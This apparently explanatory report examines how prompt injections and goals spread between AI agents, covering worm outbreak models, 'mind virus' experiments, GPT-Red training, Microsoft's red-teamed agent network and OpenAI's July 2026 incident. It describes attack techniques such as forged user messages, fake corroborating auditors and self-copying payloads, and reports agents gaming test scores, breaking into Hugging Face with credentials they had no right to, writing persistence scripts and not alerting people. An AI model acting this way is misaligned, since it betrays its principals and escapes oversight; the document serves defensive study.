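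Some attacks can spread without going through a login. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) examined agents that create subagents to help with a task. In a standard OpenClaw installation, a new subagent could inherit malicious instructions through its parent's memory. Once one of the booking company's agents was infected, the company could refuse every outside agent and the attack could still spread among its own agents.

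### How many connections would operators have to cut?

The researchers used a model from epidemiology to estimate the effect of connections and cleanup. In each cycle, every infected agent has *k* contacts, and each contact passes on the infection with probability *A*. Operators then clean up a share *g* of the infected agents, which can catch the worm again later.

Start with one infected agent among many healthy ones. After one round of contacts there are 1 + *kA* infected agents, and after cleanup there are (1 + *kA*)(1 − *g*). The outbreak shrinks if this is less than 1, which rearranges to:

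*kA* < *g* / (1 − *g*)

The researchers use continuous rates and write the condition as ln(1 + *kA*) < −ln(1 − *g*), which is equivalent.

Their average success rate is *A* = 0.63. If operators clean up half of the infected agents per cycle, *g* is 0.5 and the right-hand side is 1, so the spread dies out only if *k* is below 1 / 0.63, or about 1.6 contacts per cycle. If operators clean up only 5%, the right-hand side is 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053, and *k* has to be below about 0.08, or one contact every 12 cycles.

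The researchers assume five contacts per cycle as a baseline. With 50% cleanup, operators would have to cut about two thirds of those contacts, and with 5% cleanup about 98%. The next table shows the highest number of contacts at which the worm dies out, for the most vulnerable model, the average and the most resistant model.

| Cleaned up per cycle | *A* = 0.84 | *A* = 0.63 | *A* = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
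| 5% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 20% | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 6.3 | 10 |

With no cleanup at all, the right-hand side is zero, so any contact lets the worm keep spreading, and cutting connections only slows it. As long as healthy agents are plentiful, one infected agent becomes about a thousand in five cycles at five contacts per cycle, and in about 14 cycles at one contact per cycle. The delay could matter a lot if somebody uses it to warn operators or take down an infected skill.

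Combined with cleanup, cutting connections reduces infections even when it doesn't end the outbreak. In the model, the infected share settles at 1 + ln(1 − *g*) / ln(1 + *kA*), or at zero if that is negative. With 50% cleanup and *A* = 0.63, about 51% of agents stay infected at five contacts, 15% at two, and none at one.

The researchers conclude that cleanup alone can't prevent an outbreak across the ecosystem. That holds for the cleanup rates they tried, 5% and 50%, but by their formula a rate of 76% would be enough at five contacts. Whether anyone could clean up that fast depends on how long a cycle lasts, which the model doesn't specify. If agents interact every hour and an operator takes 20 hours on average to notice and repair an infection, the cleanup rate *g* is about 5%. At that rate, with five contacts, the worm would keep spreading even if only one contact in 50 led to an infection.

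### How far to trust the model

The formula should arguably use 73%, the share of trials that reached propagation. The 63% figure counts only trials in which the payload ran, and an agent can spread the worm without running the payload. With *A* = 0.73, the limits fall from 1.6 to 1.4 contacts at 50% cleanup, and from 0.08 to 0.07 at 5%.

Laboratory conditions, however, probably make the estimate too high. The test agents had a quiet channel, default settings and no people watching. In a real group chat, other messages would compete for the agent's attention, a person might notice an odd request, and the platform might cut off a long text. The researchers expect slower spread outside the laboratory. The models they tested also date from early 2026, and newer ones resist many known injections much better.

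But *A* also depends on how hard the attacker tries. AgentWorm used fixed templates, whereas *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) optimised an attack separately for each model. Its OpenClaw assistants never communicated directly, but they read and wrote documents that their users exchanged. The attack spread from a document into an assistant's memory, and from there into the next document. Against GPT-5.6 Luna, a working version took 4,002 development jobs to produce. A Luna assistant that read an infected document then adopted the attacker's goal 69% of the time, and one planted document reached 38% of the assistants on average. The researchers stopped a similar search against Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost. By then, the attack was reaching a second assistant in about 20% of runs. The researchers expect stronger models to make attacks more expensive rather than impossible.

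That attack relied on a server run by the attacker. Infected assistants sent it their documents and received a fresh copy of the injection. An operator could block this by allowing outgoing traffic only to approved addresses. A version without the server lost accuracy with each copy, much like AgentWorm's direct messages.

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, warn against inferring the speed of an outbreak from a one-step test. In their benchmark, four models did prohibited things in 0–5% of normal tasks, but in 40–95% of cases when they had to continue a task whose record already contained a harmful plan. These rates cover a single handover, so they don't measure how often deployed agents contact each other, whether the recipient would pass the plan on, or how soon somebody would intervene. The limit of 1.6 contacts is therefore best read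 as an illustration of how contacts and cleanup interact, not as a target for operators.

The model also assumes that all agents are identical. To relax this assumption, Wu and colleagues replace the single number *kA* with a table of how many agents of each type one infected agent of each type will infect before it recovers. The outbreak can grow if the table's largest eigenvalue, which measures overall growth from one round of infections to the next, exceeds 1. Suppose there are two types of agent, contacts are random, and half of all agents have a sandbox that makes infection impossible. Half of an infected agent's contacts then can't catch the infection, so at 50% cleanup the limit doubles from 1.6 to 3.2 contacts. If 90% had sandboxes, agents could keep all five contacts and 24% cleanup would be enough. Operators who sandbox their own agents therefore also make it safer for everyone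 else to stay connected.

In the model, cleaned-up agents are exactly as vulnerable as they were before infection. This overestimates the risk of reinfection if operators turn on sandboxing after their first infection, and underestimates it if they restore the agent but leave the source of the infection in place. In one simulation in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a single document kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps. Resetting an assistant's memory doesn't help for long if it reads the same document again, so cleanup has to include shared files as well as agents.

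### Selective refusal

The formula treats all contacts alike, as if operators cut them at random. Random cuts remove honest and infected contacts in the same proportion, so operators who went from five contacts to 1.6 would also lose 68% of their useful connections.

Operators could instead try to refuse only infected contacts. Let *s* be the share of infected contacts they refuse and *f* the share of honest ones. The worm then spreads according to *k*(1 − *s*)*A*, and the operators keep a share 1 − *f* of their honest contacts. If they could refuse 68% of infected contacts and only 5% of honest ones, they would get the same protection as from refusing 68% of all contacts at random, but keep 95% of the honest ones.

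This also explains why logins do so little. Among approved partners, infected and healthy agents present equally valid credentials, so a rule based on credentials refuses both at the same rate. Against a worm already inside the group, tightening such a rule works no better than cutting connections at random. To make *s* larger than *f*, an operator needs a sign of infection, such as a partner's report that somebody hijacked its agent, or a request to change the reader's own instructions. After such a report, the booking company could suspend that one hotel until its owner had repaired the agent. Command restrictions make infections harder to detect, because an infected agent that does no visible damage may never be reported.

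An operator can also choose connections by their position in the network. Suppose one coordinating agent exchanges messages with 20 others that never talk to each other. A worm that infects the coordinator can reach all 20, even though the agents average only 1.9 contacts each. Cutting half the links at random would still let it reach ten. If the coordinator alone had an effective sandbox, the worm couldn't pass through it from one agent to another, and the operator wouldn't have to cut any links.

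Real networks may well be this uneven. In the larger simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, which had 30 agents each, 53% of infected agents infected nobody. The 20% that spread it most caused 69% of the transmissions. Each of the three biggest spreaders was the most widely read agent in its run. The researchers suggest screening widely shared documents first, but didn't test how much this would reduce the spread.

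In the travel example, the coordinator is the booking company's agent, which exchanges messages with hundreds of hotels. A small hotel that deals only with the booking company can spread the worm only by infecting that agent. Refusing unknown hotels would block some of the ways the worm could get in, but protecting the company's agent would do more for everyone else. The hotels also have at least as much reason to be careful about the connection as the company does.

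## Refusing the message instead of the sender

The booking company could leave its travel agent open to every hotel and have it refuse harmful messages instead of unknown senders, which is called content-level refusal. This would let the small Lisbon hotel in, and it could stop a harmful message from an approved partner, which a login can't do. Models have become much better at it, and in one set of experiments a short warning stopped self-copying messages almost completely. But a model can't detect a false claim it has no way to check, so content-level refusal works best when ordinary software checks some claims and limits the damage from the rest.

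### Six coding agents and a planted idea

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah et al., 2026) examines whether ideas and goals can spread between agents through ordinary conversation, with each agent that adopts them persuading others to adopt them and pass them on.

In their first experiment, six agents shared a workspace and a queue of programming tasks, and each ran for 30 turns. The agents could edit files, run commands, message each other and write to a memory file. The researchers planted an idea in one agent's system prompt, the instructions a model reads before any conversation, and limited that agent to sending private messages. They tested two fairly benign ideas, concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems, and two others, the global dominance of one country and the dominance of AI over humans. To find persuasive wording, they had a language model, Kimi K2.5, rewrite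 a pool of prompts over several generations and kept the ones that spread best. They chose Kimi because Claude models refused to write such prompts.

An agent can discuss whales politely without adopting the cause, so the researchers needed a way to tell the difference. Judging the conversations and questioning the agents afterwards both gave noisy results, so they used the agents' memory files. At the end of a run, they warned each agent that it was about to lose its context and gave it one more turn to write. A language model then scored each file from 0 to 3, and only a 3, for clearly advocating the idea, counted as an infection. This measure leaves out agents that were only partly persuaded and agents that don't write things down. DeepSeek V3.2 recorded nothing about AI welfare, which the researchers attribute mainly to limited ability.

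DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash adopted AI supremacy in some trials, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not adopt it in any. The benign ideas spread much more widely, including among models that rejected the harmful ones. In one run, a team of Haiku agents wrote code for translating whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers. Whoever assigned the agents' programming tasks would probably not have considered this harmless, but a filter that blocked only dangerous ideas would have let it through.

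The idea of AI supremacy led some Gemini agents to abandon their tasks and write scripts that would bring it back at each restart. Seriously harmful actions were rare, but in one of 20 trials, an agent sent commands to the cloud service that hosted its workspace.

The network's layout also affected how many agents adopted the idea. In the fully connected layout, the infected agent could message all five others. Far fewer agents adopted the idea in the "separate" layout, where the infected agent could message only one other, which could then message the rest. The first agent did much of the persuading itself, and the agent it persuaded usually failed to persuade others. The wording may partly explain that failure, because the researchers had optimised it for the fully connected layout.

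### Spreading from one agent to the next

A large outbreak needs many such steps, so the researchers tested them separately. In their chain experiment, an infected agent exchanged messages with one fresh agent at a time. When a session ended, each agent lost the conversation and kept only its files. As in OpenClaw, one of those files held the agent's standing instructions and became part of its system prompt at the next start. Newly infected agents then met fresh ones.

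Ideas changed as agents retold them. After several steps, a text promoting American dominance had become a remark about the Linux software and computer chips that the agents ran on. It kept spreading, but without the original ideology. The automated search avoided this by producing texts that included instructions to copy them exactly.

The researchers then tried texts that made agents create a file advertising a cryptocurrency, tamper with a programming tool, delete a user's files, or install software from an unknown source. All four spread on both Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. A fifth text, meant to leak secrets, failed completely on Haiku but had some success on Gemini.

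Success depended on where the spreading agent had stored the text:

| Where the text was | Share of infected agents | Infected the next agent | Spreader failed | Target resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted in the first agent | Not applicable | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Instruction file | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file only | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

After the first step, an infected agent passed on the text in about 50% of meetings, an average of the last two rows weighted by how common each was. At that rate, an outbreak grows if each infected agent meets more than two uninfected ones. If the text were only in files other than the instruction file, each would have to meet more than about six, because agents often overlooked the text when they woke up. This supports sealing the instruction file, which also blocked AgentWorm, although an attacker might find a better way to use the remaining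 files.

Results again varied by model. Sonnet 4.6 was immune even when the researchers planted the text in its own instruction file. It deleted the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku 4.5, even though it had rejected AI supremacy in the coding experiment. A company can't assume a model that resists an extreme ideology will also resist an odd housekeeping request.

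Idle agents with blank instructions were the easiest to infect. Giving agents a task reduced the spread, mainly because infected agents got distracted and forgot to pass the text on. Agents also became more suspicious when the researchers presented the conversation as part of a social network. In a local copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, the search didn't find a text that spread by persuasion alone. A version for Gemini 3 Flash had moderate success, but it relied on an install script that overwrote the agent's instruction file. On the real Moltbook, the researchers found several attempts, but none spread very successfully.

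Maria's travel agent has a task and no prior relationship with the hotel, so it is probably harder to infect than the idle agents in the chain. But the researchers' search method was fairly basic, and they expect that existing techniques for breaking models' safeguards could improve it.

### Why a short warning worked

The most effective defence in the experiment also took the least effort. The researchers added a paragraph to the default instruction file that warned of "patterns of thought that attempt to spread themselves". Infection stopped almost completely, even when they repeated the search with warned agents as the targets. In many cases the warned agent persuaded the infected one to remove the text. Contact between agents can therefore cure an infection as well as spread one, a possibility that the AgentWorm researchers' outbreak model leaves out.

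Prompt rules were much less effective against AgentWorm, which still succeeded in 37% of trials under the strongest version of the rules. Those rules were also specific, so specific wording can't be the whole explanation.

A more likely reason is that the mind virus was easier to recognise. It is an open request to adopt a text and pass it on, which is what the warning describes. AgentWorm's change looked like a legitimate update, so the model had to infer that the rule covered it. AgentWorm's text could also end up in the same trusted file as the rule, whereas in the chain experiment the warning was already in the target's instruction file when the attack arrived as a message from another agent.

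The models also differed. Most of the mind virus experiments used Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and the AgentWorm defence tests used neither. Giving AgentWorm's targets the mind virus warning would help separate these explanations.

A short warning is still worth including because it takes almost no effort to add, and legitimate messages rarely ask an agent to rewrite its instructions and recruit others. But the infection rate doesn't show whether a warned agent also becomes too suspicious of useful messages. Filtering messages by style would be a poor substitute. Many of the evolved texts used mystical or science-fiction language, and removing it made the harmful ones spread less well on average, but the search also found texts that spread well without it.

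### Training a model against an automated attacker

A developer can also train the model to resist attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attack model that learned by playing against a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when it caused a failure, such as a successful injection. The defenders earned a reward for resisting the attack and completing the user's task, so they could not do well by refusing everything.

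OpenAI then compared GPT-Red with human testers on scenarios that GPT-Red had not seen in training. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the humans in 13%. A company relying on human testing alone could have badly underestimated the risk.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and now succeed less than 10% of the time. OpenAI reports no loss of ordinary capabilities and attributes the gains to better resistance rather than to refusing legitimate requests.

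Indirect injections remain harder to resist. According to TechRepublic, they succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol and 2.94% against the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports 99.99% robustness to direct injections and 97.13% to indirect ones for the later GPT-6 Sol. If the tests are comparable, the failure rate fell between the two Sol models by about four fifths for direct attacks but only about a quarter for indirect ones.

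Even the indirect rate might be acceptable for Maria. In the earlier example, she gained from connecting as long as the chance of a successful attack was below about 4%. If every hotel agent were hostile and made one attempt against a model that fails 3.77% of the time, she would roughly break even. If each hostile agent made 20 independent attempts, at least one would succeed 54% of the time, and she should accept connections from strangers only if fewer than about 7% of them were hostile. Most hotels presumably want her booking, so accepting them could still be reasonable, provided that she can't lose more than €2,000.

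Better resistance also slows worms. Suppose each contact passes on a self-copying message 3.77% of the time, instead of AgentWorm's average of 63%. If operators clean up 5% of infected agents per cycle, the worm dies out when *kA* is below 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053. Agents could then have up to 0.053 / 0.0377, or about 1.4, contacts per cycle before the worm could persist, compared with 0.08 before. In the formula, making a model half as easy to infect has the same effect as cutting half its contacts, but the agent keeps its honest partners.

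Both calculations may underestimate the risk from a peer agent. Its main advantage as an attacker is that it can hold a conversation, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) lists multi-turn conversational attacks among GPT-Red's weaknesses. A low failure rate against GPT-Red is therefore weaker evidence of safety against an agent that builds up to its attack over ten messages.

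### Injections that copy themselves in email, files and Slack

GPT-Red also found injections that reproduce themselves. Its goal in these runs was to make the target perform an unwanted task and repeat the injection where others could read it. OpenAI disclosed the injections on 25 September 2026 in the post "Self-replicating prompt injections exist". According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade-press report, OpenAI had found them in June while training GPT-5.6.

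Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, describes examples from three settings:

- **Email.** A user asked an agent to answer a message, and hidden text in the message got the agent to include the whole original in its reply.
- **Files.** A fake system warning led an agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file. In another case, an agent removed a security scan from a build script.
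- **Slack.** A series of messages gradually drew an agent away from its task until it sent messages for the attacker and reposted the injection.

The email and file tests used research models based on GPT-5.4-mini, and the Slack test used GPT-5.5. All the tests were simulated, and OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulation. Each published example shows one agent copying the injection, which is the step a worm needs to spread. None of the examples tracks the injection through a chain of agents, and they don't give an infection rate for the outbreak formula.

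The email example also shows why copying can be hard to detect. Email programs routinely quote the message they are answering, so the model has to notice when quoting serves someone else's purpose. The booking company could avoid relying on the model's judgment by having its software remove a stranger's text from outgoing messages. The travel agent then couldn't forward the hotel's exact terms to Maria unless the company made an exception for messages to her.

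OpenAI has made self-copying one of GPT-Red's training goals and expects future models to resist it better. This training should help most against the kinds of self-copying GPT-Red can find.

### Can injection ever be fully prevented?

Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that OpenAI thinks some attacks on AI browsers are likely to persist despite training. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that no fixed policy can block every attack without also blocking some legitimate requests.

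Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian begin by pointing out that an attack need not look like an instruction. Suppose the hotel's agent writes that Maria has already approved a €200 deposit. The same words would be useful information if she had approved it and fraud if she hadn't. They borrow a privacy theory called contextual integrity, which judges a flow of information by who sends it, who receives it, whose information it is, what kind it is, and on what authority it is shared. An attacker makes a false claim about one of these, chosen so that the action would be appropriate if the claim were true.

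Their proof compares two situations that the agent can't tell apart, even after every check available to it. In one, paying the deposit is right. In the other, an attacker has created the same appearance. Because the agent has the same information in both, it must pay with the same probability in both. Call that probability *q*:

- It carries out the attack with probability *q*.
- It blocks the legitimate payment with probability 1 − *q*.

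The two error rates add up to 1, so reducing one raises the other by the same amount. A more capable model faces the same trade-off, because it still lacks the fact that would settle the question.

This argument is valid but proves less than the paper's title suggests. It applies only if two such situations exist, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that this depends on what the agent can verify. The booking company's software can look up whether Maria approved a deposit, or ask her. Either check lets it distinguish the two situations. They reply that attackers can invent an unlimited range of contexts and that each check covers only some of them. That is plausible for claims about the outside world, such as a claim that another guest is about to take the last room.

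Their best-known experiment mostly concerns a claim that software could check. They gave an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 a user's request that didn't authorise it to send anything. An automated attacker that knew the assistant's system prompt then wrote emails meant to make the assistant send one anyway. In each of 150 scenarios, the attacker had three series of up to 15 attempts. It succeeded in 96.7% of cases, compared with 0.67% for unoptimised emails. The same emails worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%.

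The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user. The assistant accepted the forgery, but its software would have had a record of what the user really wrote. Checking messages against that record would stop the trick without blocking any genuine approval. The experiment is strong evidence against letting a model alone decide whether someone has given permission, but weaker evidence that the problem has no solution.

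Attacks that relied on persuasion instead of forged permission did worse against the same model. They rarely succeeded against Sonnet 4.6. They reached a 79.0% success rate against GPT-5.2, but the attacker sometimes broke its rules by claiming that the user had agreed, so the rate for persuasion alone is probably lower.

Existing filters offer little help with false claims. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote pairs of emails that differed in one clause, with one version claiming that the assistant already had authority to act. They tested two injection classifiers on 8,400 of these emails, and the classifiers scored 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. Training a model to resist injections can also make it more likely to act on such claims. When the user had authorised only reading, an ordinary Llama model replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority, while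 a version trained against injections replied to 88.2%.

Clear limits from the user worked much better. In another test, a colleague emailed the assistant asking it to do a permitted task and also to send an outsider a message that nobody had approved. GPT-5.2 sent the message in 65% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that external communication needed approval, the rate fell to zero for GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6, and to 12% for GPT-5.2. As with the mind virus warning, the model only had to recognise an act that the instruction named. Maria could likewise tell her agent never to pay a deposit without asking her, though she would then have to answer each time it asked.

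People face the same trade-off as agents. A hotel clerk can't always tell whether a caller who mentions the manager's approval is lying. Hotels still take calls from strangers, but they can limit what the clerk may do, as in OpenAI's customer-service comparison. This suggests that the impossibility argument is a better reason to limit connections than to refuse strangers altogether.

Knowing the sender can still improve a model's judgment of the message. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested agents whose users had let another party make certain kinds of request. Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of requests that went beyond that permission when it had no history with the other party, and 7.0% after one to ten legitimate requests from that party. GPT-5.4's rate fell less, from 36.2% to 24.5%. Both models were therefore worse at refusing a bad request from a new contact than from a familiar one, even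 though they could read both in full. However, a patient attacker can behave well at first and use the early exchanges to shift the agent's idea of what is normal.

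## When agents already know each other: Microsoft's test network and OpenAI's July 2026 incident

If models are better at refusing a familiar partner's bad requests than a stranger's, the booking company might let its travel agent deal only with agents it has known for a while, agents that others rate highly, or agents from a developer it trusts. Two cases from 2026 test whether these are good reasons to trust an agent. On a Microsoft network, attackers used agents that already belonged to the community. At OpenAI, hundreds of agents from one developer joined an attack on another company, and no person had asked for the attack.

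### A network in which agents rated each other

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents. Each agent acted for a person, and a timer woke it every few minutes to act on its own. The agents ran on models ranging from GPT-4o to GPT-5-class ones. They posted in a public forum, sent private messages, scheduled meetings and traded goods. By the time of the tests, they had been talking to each other for weeks.

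The platform also had a reputation system. Agents voted each other up or down, and an agent with a low score lost access to some tools. Agents had to wait 30 minutes between posts, and the platform limited their tool use.

In the simplest attack, the researchers sent one agent a message, framed as a relay game, with instructions to fetch its principal's private wallet data, send the data back, pick another agent from the directory and forward the instructions. All six agents in the test group did so. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than 12 minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. By then every agent had leaked its data, and the loop had used more than 100 model calls, billed to the people the agents worked for. Each agent forwarded the message to just one other, so the test doesn't measure how fast a version with several recipients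 would spread.

Another attack exploited the agents' votes. The attacker manipulated one agent into posting a false warning about a second agent, then nudged a few others to upvote and comment on it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that had posted it. Some agents invented evidence, claiming for example that the accused agent had been "probing for access permissions". One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and got more downvotes than upvotes. An operator that relied on the votes would have trusted this sceptic less and kept trusting the agents that spread the story. The attacker didn't risk its own reputation because it never posted anything.

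The attacker could also fake corroboration. It registered three agents with official-sounding names through ordinary sign-up. Each wrote to the same agent about an invented audit and named the other two as colleagues who could confirm it. One victim heard from all three within eight seconds and replied with the names of five agents it had exchanged private messages with and a summary of each conversation. Another victim added the attacker's text to its own system prompt.

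These victims were trying to be careful, and checking with several sources is normally sensible. If three independent agents each had a 10% chance of vouching for a false audit, all three would do so only 0.1% of the time. If one attacker controls all three, they always agree, so the extra confirmations add no evidence. Some agents, including one that noted "a chorus is not a credential", saw this and refused.

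The fourth attack used an unwitting go-between. The attacker told one agent that it was another agent's "onboarding buddy" and should ask about that agent's set-up and report back. The go-between turned this short order into a friendly questionnaire. Over five messages, the other agent told it about a disability accommodation, a medical schedule, a preferred pharmacy and an emergency contact, and the go-between passed everything on. The go-between was a real member of the network, and none of its messages mentioned the attacker.

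### What the ratings caught and what they missed

Microsoft Research doesn't report any attack that the ratings stopped. Ratings could presumably stop an agent that misbehaves openly under its own name, such as a spammer, because others would vote it down until it lost its tools. But these attackers used private messages, new accounts or other agents' good reputations. The harm came from whoever had prompted an account to send a message, but the rating applied only to the account that sent it.

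The ratings may have deterred cruder attacks, but there was no comparison network without ratings, so nobody can say how many. Microsoft Research gives success rates only for the relay game. For the false audit, it says only that "many" agents fell for it and a subset resisted. Some of the models were old by 2026, and newer ones would probably refuse more often.

The votes did help with an unplanned defence. One agent, whose system prompt contained only a general instruction to protect its principal's data, began to warn others about suspicious content. Another wrote a privacy manifesto that became a top post. Other agents later echoed the manifesto's language when they refused attacks that had worked before. As in the mind virus experiments, contact between agents spread resistance as well as attacks.

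I wouldn't build a security plan on this, because Microsoft Research doesn't report how much less successful the attacks became, and the norm depended on a few agents that happened to write well-liked posts. The smear campaign also began with what looked like a security warning, so agents that learn to heed warnings may become easier to turn against an innocent member of the network.

A rating can still be useful to Maria. Suppose, with invented figures, that fraudsters run 5% of unknown hotel agents, that outsiders have hijacked 1% of the honest ones, and that every attack succeeds. About 6% of unknown agents are then dangerous, above the 4% threshold from the earlier example. If fraudsters run only 0.1% of highly rated agents, the risk among those falls to about 1.1%, and Maria should connect. But almost all of the remaining risk comes from hijacked agents, which the rating doesn't detect.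 If a worm raises the hijacked share to 10%, the risk among highly rated agents rises to about 10%, while their ratings may not have changed.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into software through one specified weakness. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work for METR and one for Redwood Research, both of which research risks from AI.

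About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. The agents worked together on ways to get a passing score anyway, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how OpenAI scored the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

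No outsider had hijacked these agents. As their operator, OpenAI had in effect refused every connection between them, and they connected anyway.

### What the investigators could see

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning, and estimate that these cover just over 90% of the activity on the board. Their agreement with OpenAI limited them to seven questions and to events up to 13 July. They couldn't examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also couldn't run the research model themselves, because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident.

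OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. It let the investigators quote 30 extracts from the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased the others. They say OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted in the report. They took no payment, but used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They acknowledge that wanting companies to remain willing to invite investigators affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

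Most transcripts were far too long for people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol agents read them. That model had taken part in the attack, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. The message count is fairly reliable because it comes from a copy of the board. The figure of 700 attackers and the findings about motives depend on GPT-5.6 Sol's readings, and a few mistakes would matter most for rare behaviour.

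### How agents treated requests from their peers

The agents' first requests were modest. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent in an earlier training run in May left a note asking others to upload a file it lacked. In July, the first message on the main board was from an agent asking for ideas about a task it had found impossible.

Within a day, some agents were giving work to others. One coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, though no principal had given it any authority. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Wijk and colleagues think the agents may have mistaken such assignments for instructions. An OpenAI researcher told Wijk's team that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. OpenAI itself found that the agents "did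 not consistently distrust goals passed along by other agents".

Some requests went against the recipient's interests. Coordinators wanted volunteers for experiments that would probably make the volunteer fail its own task, and they sent recruiters to find agents with little budget left. One agent promised to take part, reasoning that "We should obey collective", but later tried to delay by two hours. A peer urged it to keep its promise because the result would help hundreds of others. The agent weighed its reluctance against fairness and decided to go ahead, although the investigators couldn't confirm that it did.

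Deadlines added to the pressure. An agent that planned to run code on Hugging Face's systems paused when it recognised that it had no permission. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Separately, an agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and took their silence as consent. A request that leaves no time to ask a person is suspicious in itself, and the booking company's software could hold any such request until Maria answers.

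However, direct orders were probably not the main reason agents joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when it began, more than 90% quickly took part. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive per agent. It labelled 97 as wanting information about the scoring or access to it, 25 as following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely, but if they are roughly right, most agents joined because they already wanted what the attack might get them.

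Peers still made it easier for an agent to override its doubts. One agent acknowledged that attacking outside systems went beyond its task, but reasoned "task impossible, peers doing it" and continued. The number of peers was poor evidence that the attack was acceptable, because nearly all of them ran on the same model and faced similar tasks, so they were likely to make the same mistake. The three fake auditors on Microsoft's network were similarly bound to agree with each other.

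After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents built their own authentication by signing their messages cryptographically. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had posted keys and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed order without checking the signature. A check would only have confirmed which agent sent the order, and none of the agents had the right to give it.

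### Which agents declined?

The investigators describe one agent that refused to take part at all because it noticed that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face and judged this to be malicious. It based its decision on what the other agent was doing and gave no weight to their common origin.

Another agent obtained a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but held back from doing either because of the ethical risk. It still went on investigating and kept using credentials it had no right to.

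In a third case, one agent stopped another from emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. The first agent had found access to an email account, but it worried that the email would be social engineering, meaning the manipulation of a person, so it asked on the board for consent or a veto. The second agent vetoed the email for that reason, and the first complied. The second agent had the same name as the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials and uploaded the first malicious dataset. They were probably the same agent, since names on the board usually belonged to one agent. If so, it objected to deceiving a person while helping to break into a company. One good refusal is therefore weak evidence of what an agent will do next.

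These cases don't establish a refusal rate. Fewer than one in ten of the 533 agents failed to join quickly, but the investigators don't say whether those agents objected, were busy with something else or had stopped running. They found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but that ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did. Recognising a bad request is therefore not enough to make a model refuse it.

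### Did any agent consider telling people?

A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents, less than 0.5% of the total, that considered alerting people to what others were doing. None did. One agent that came across exposed credentials reasoned that reporting them wasn't its task. Another recognised a serious breach at Hugging Face but noted that there was no user to tell, and a third thought it had no way to report anything outside. None of them looked for a way to report. Some agents treated the group as the authority on its own misconduct and raised the alarm on the message board instead. One of these called for urgent containment after it saw a private key in some logs.

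A reporting channel might have helped those few agents, but somebody also has to act on the report. On 27 June, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to an earlier message board that agents were using during the same kind of test. The staff on call advised that the run didn't have to stop. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. The booking company would therefore need to give its travel agent a way to report a suspicious hotel to a person who can suspend the connection, and keep that channel separate from the one the agents share.

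### A hijacked partner and a partner with its own goal

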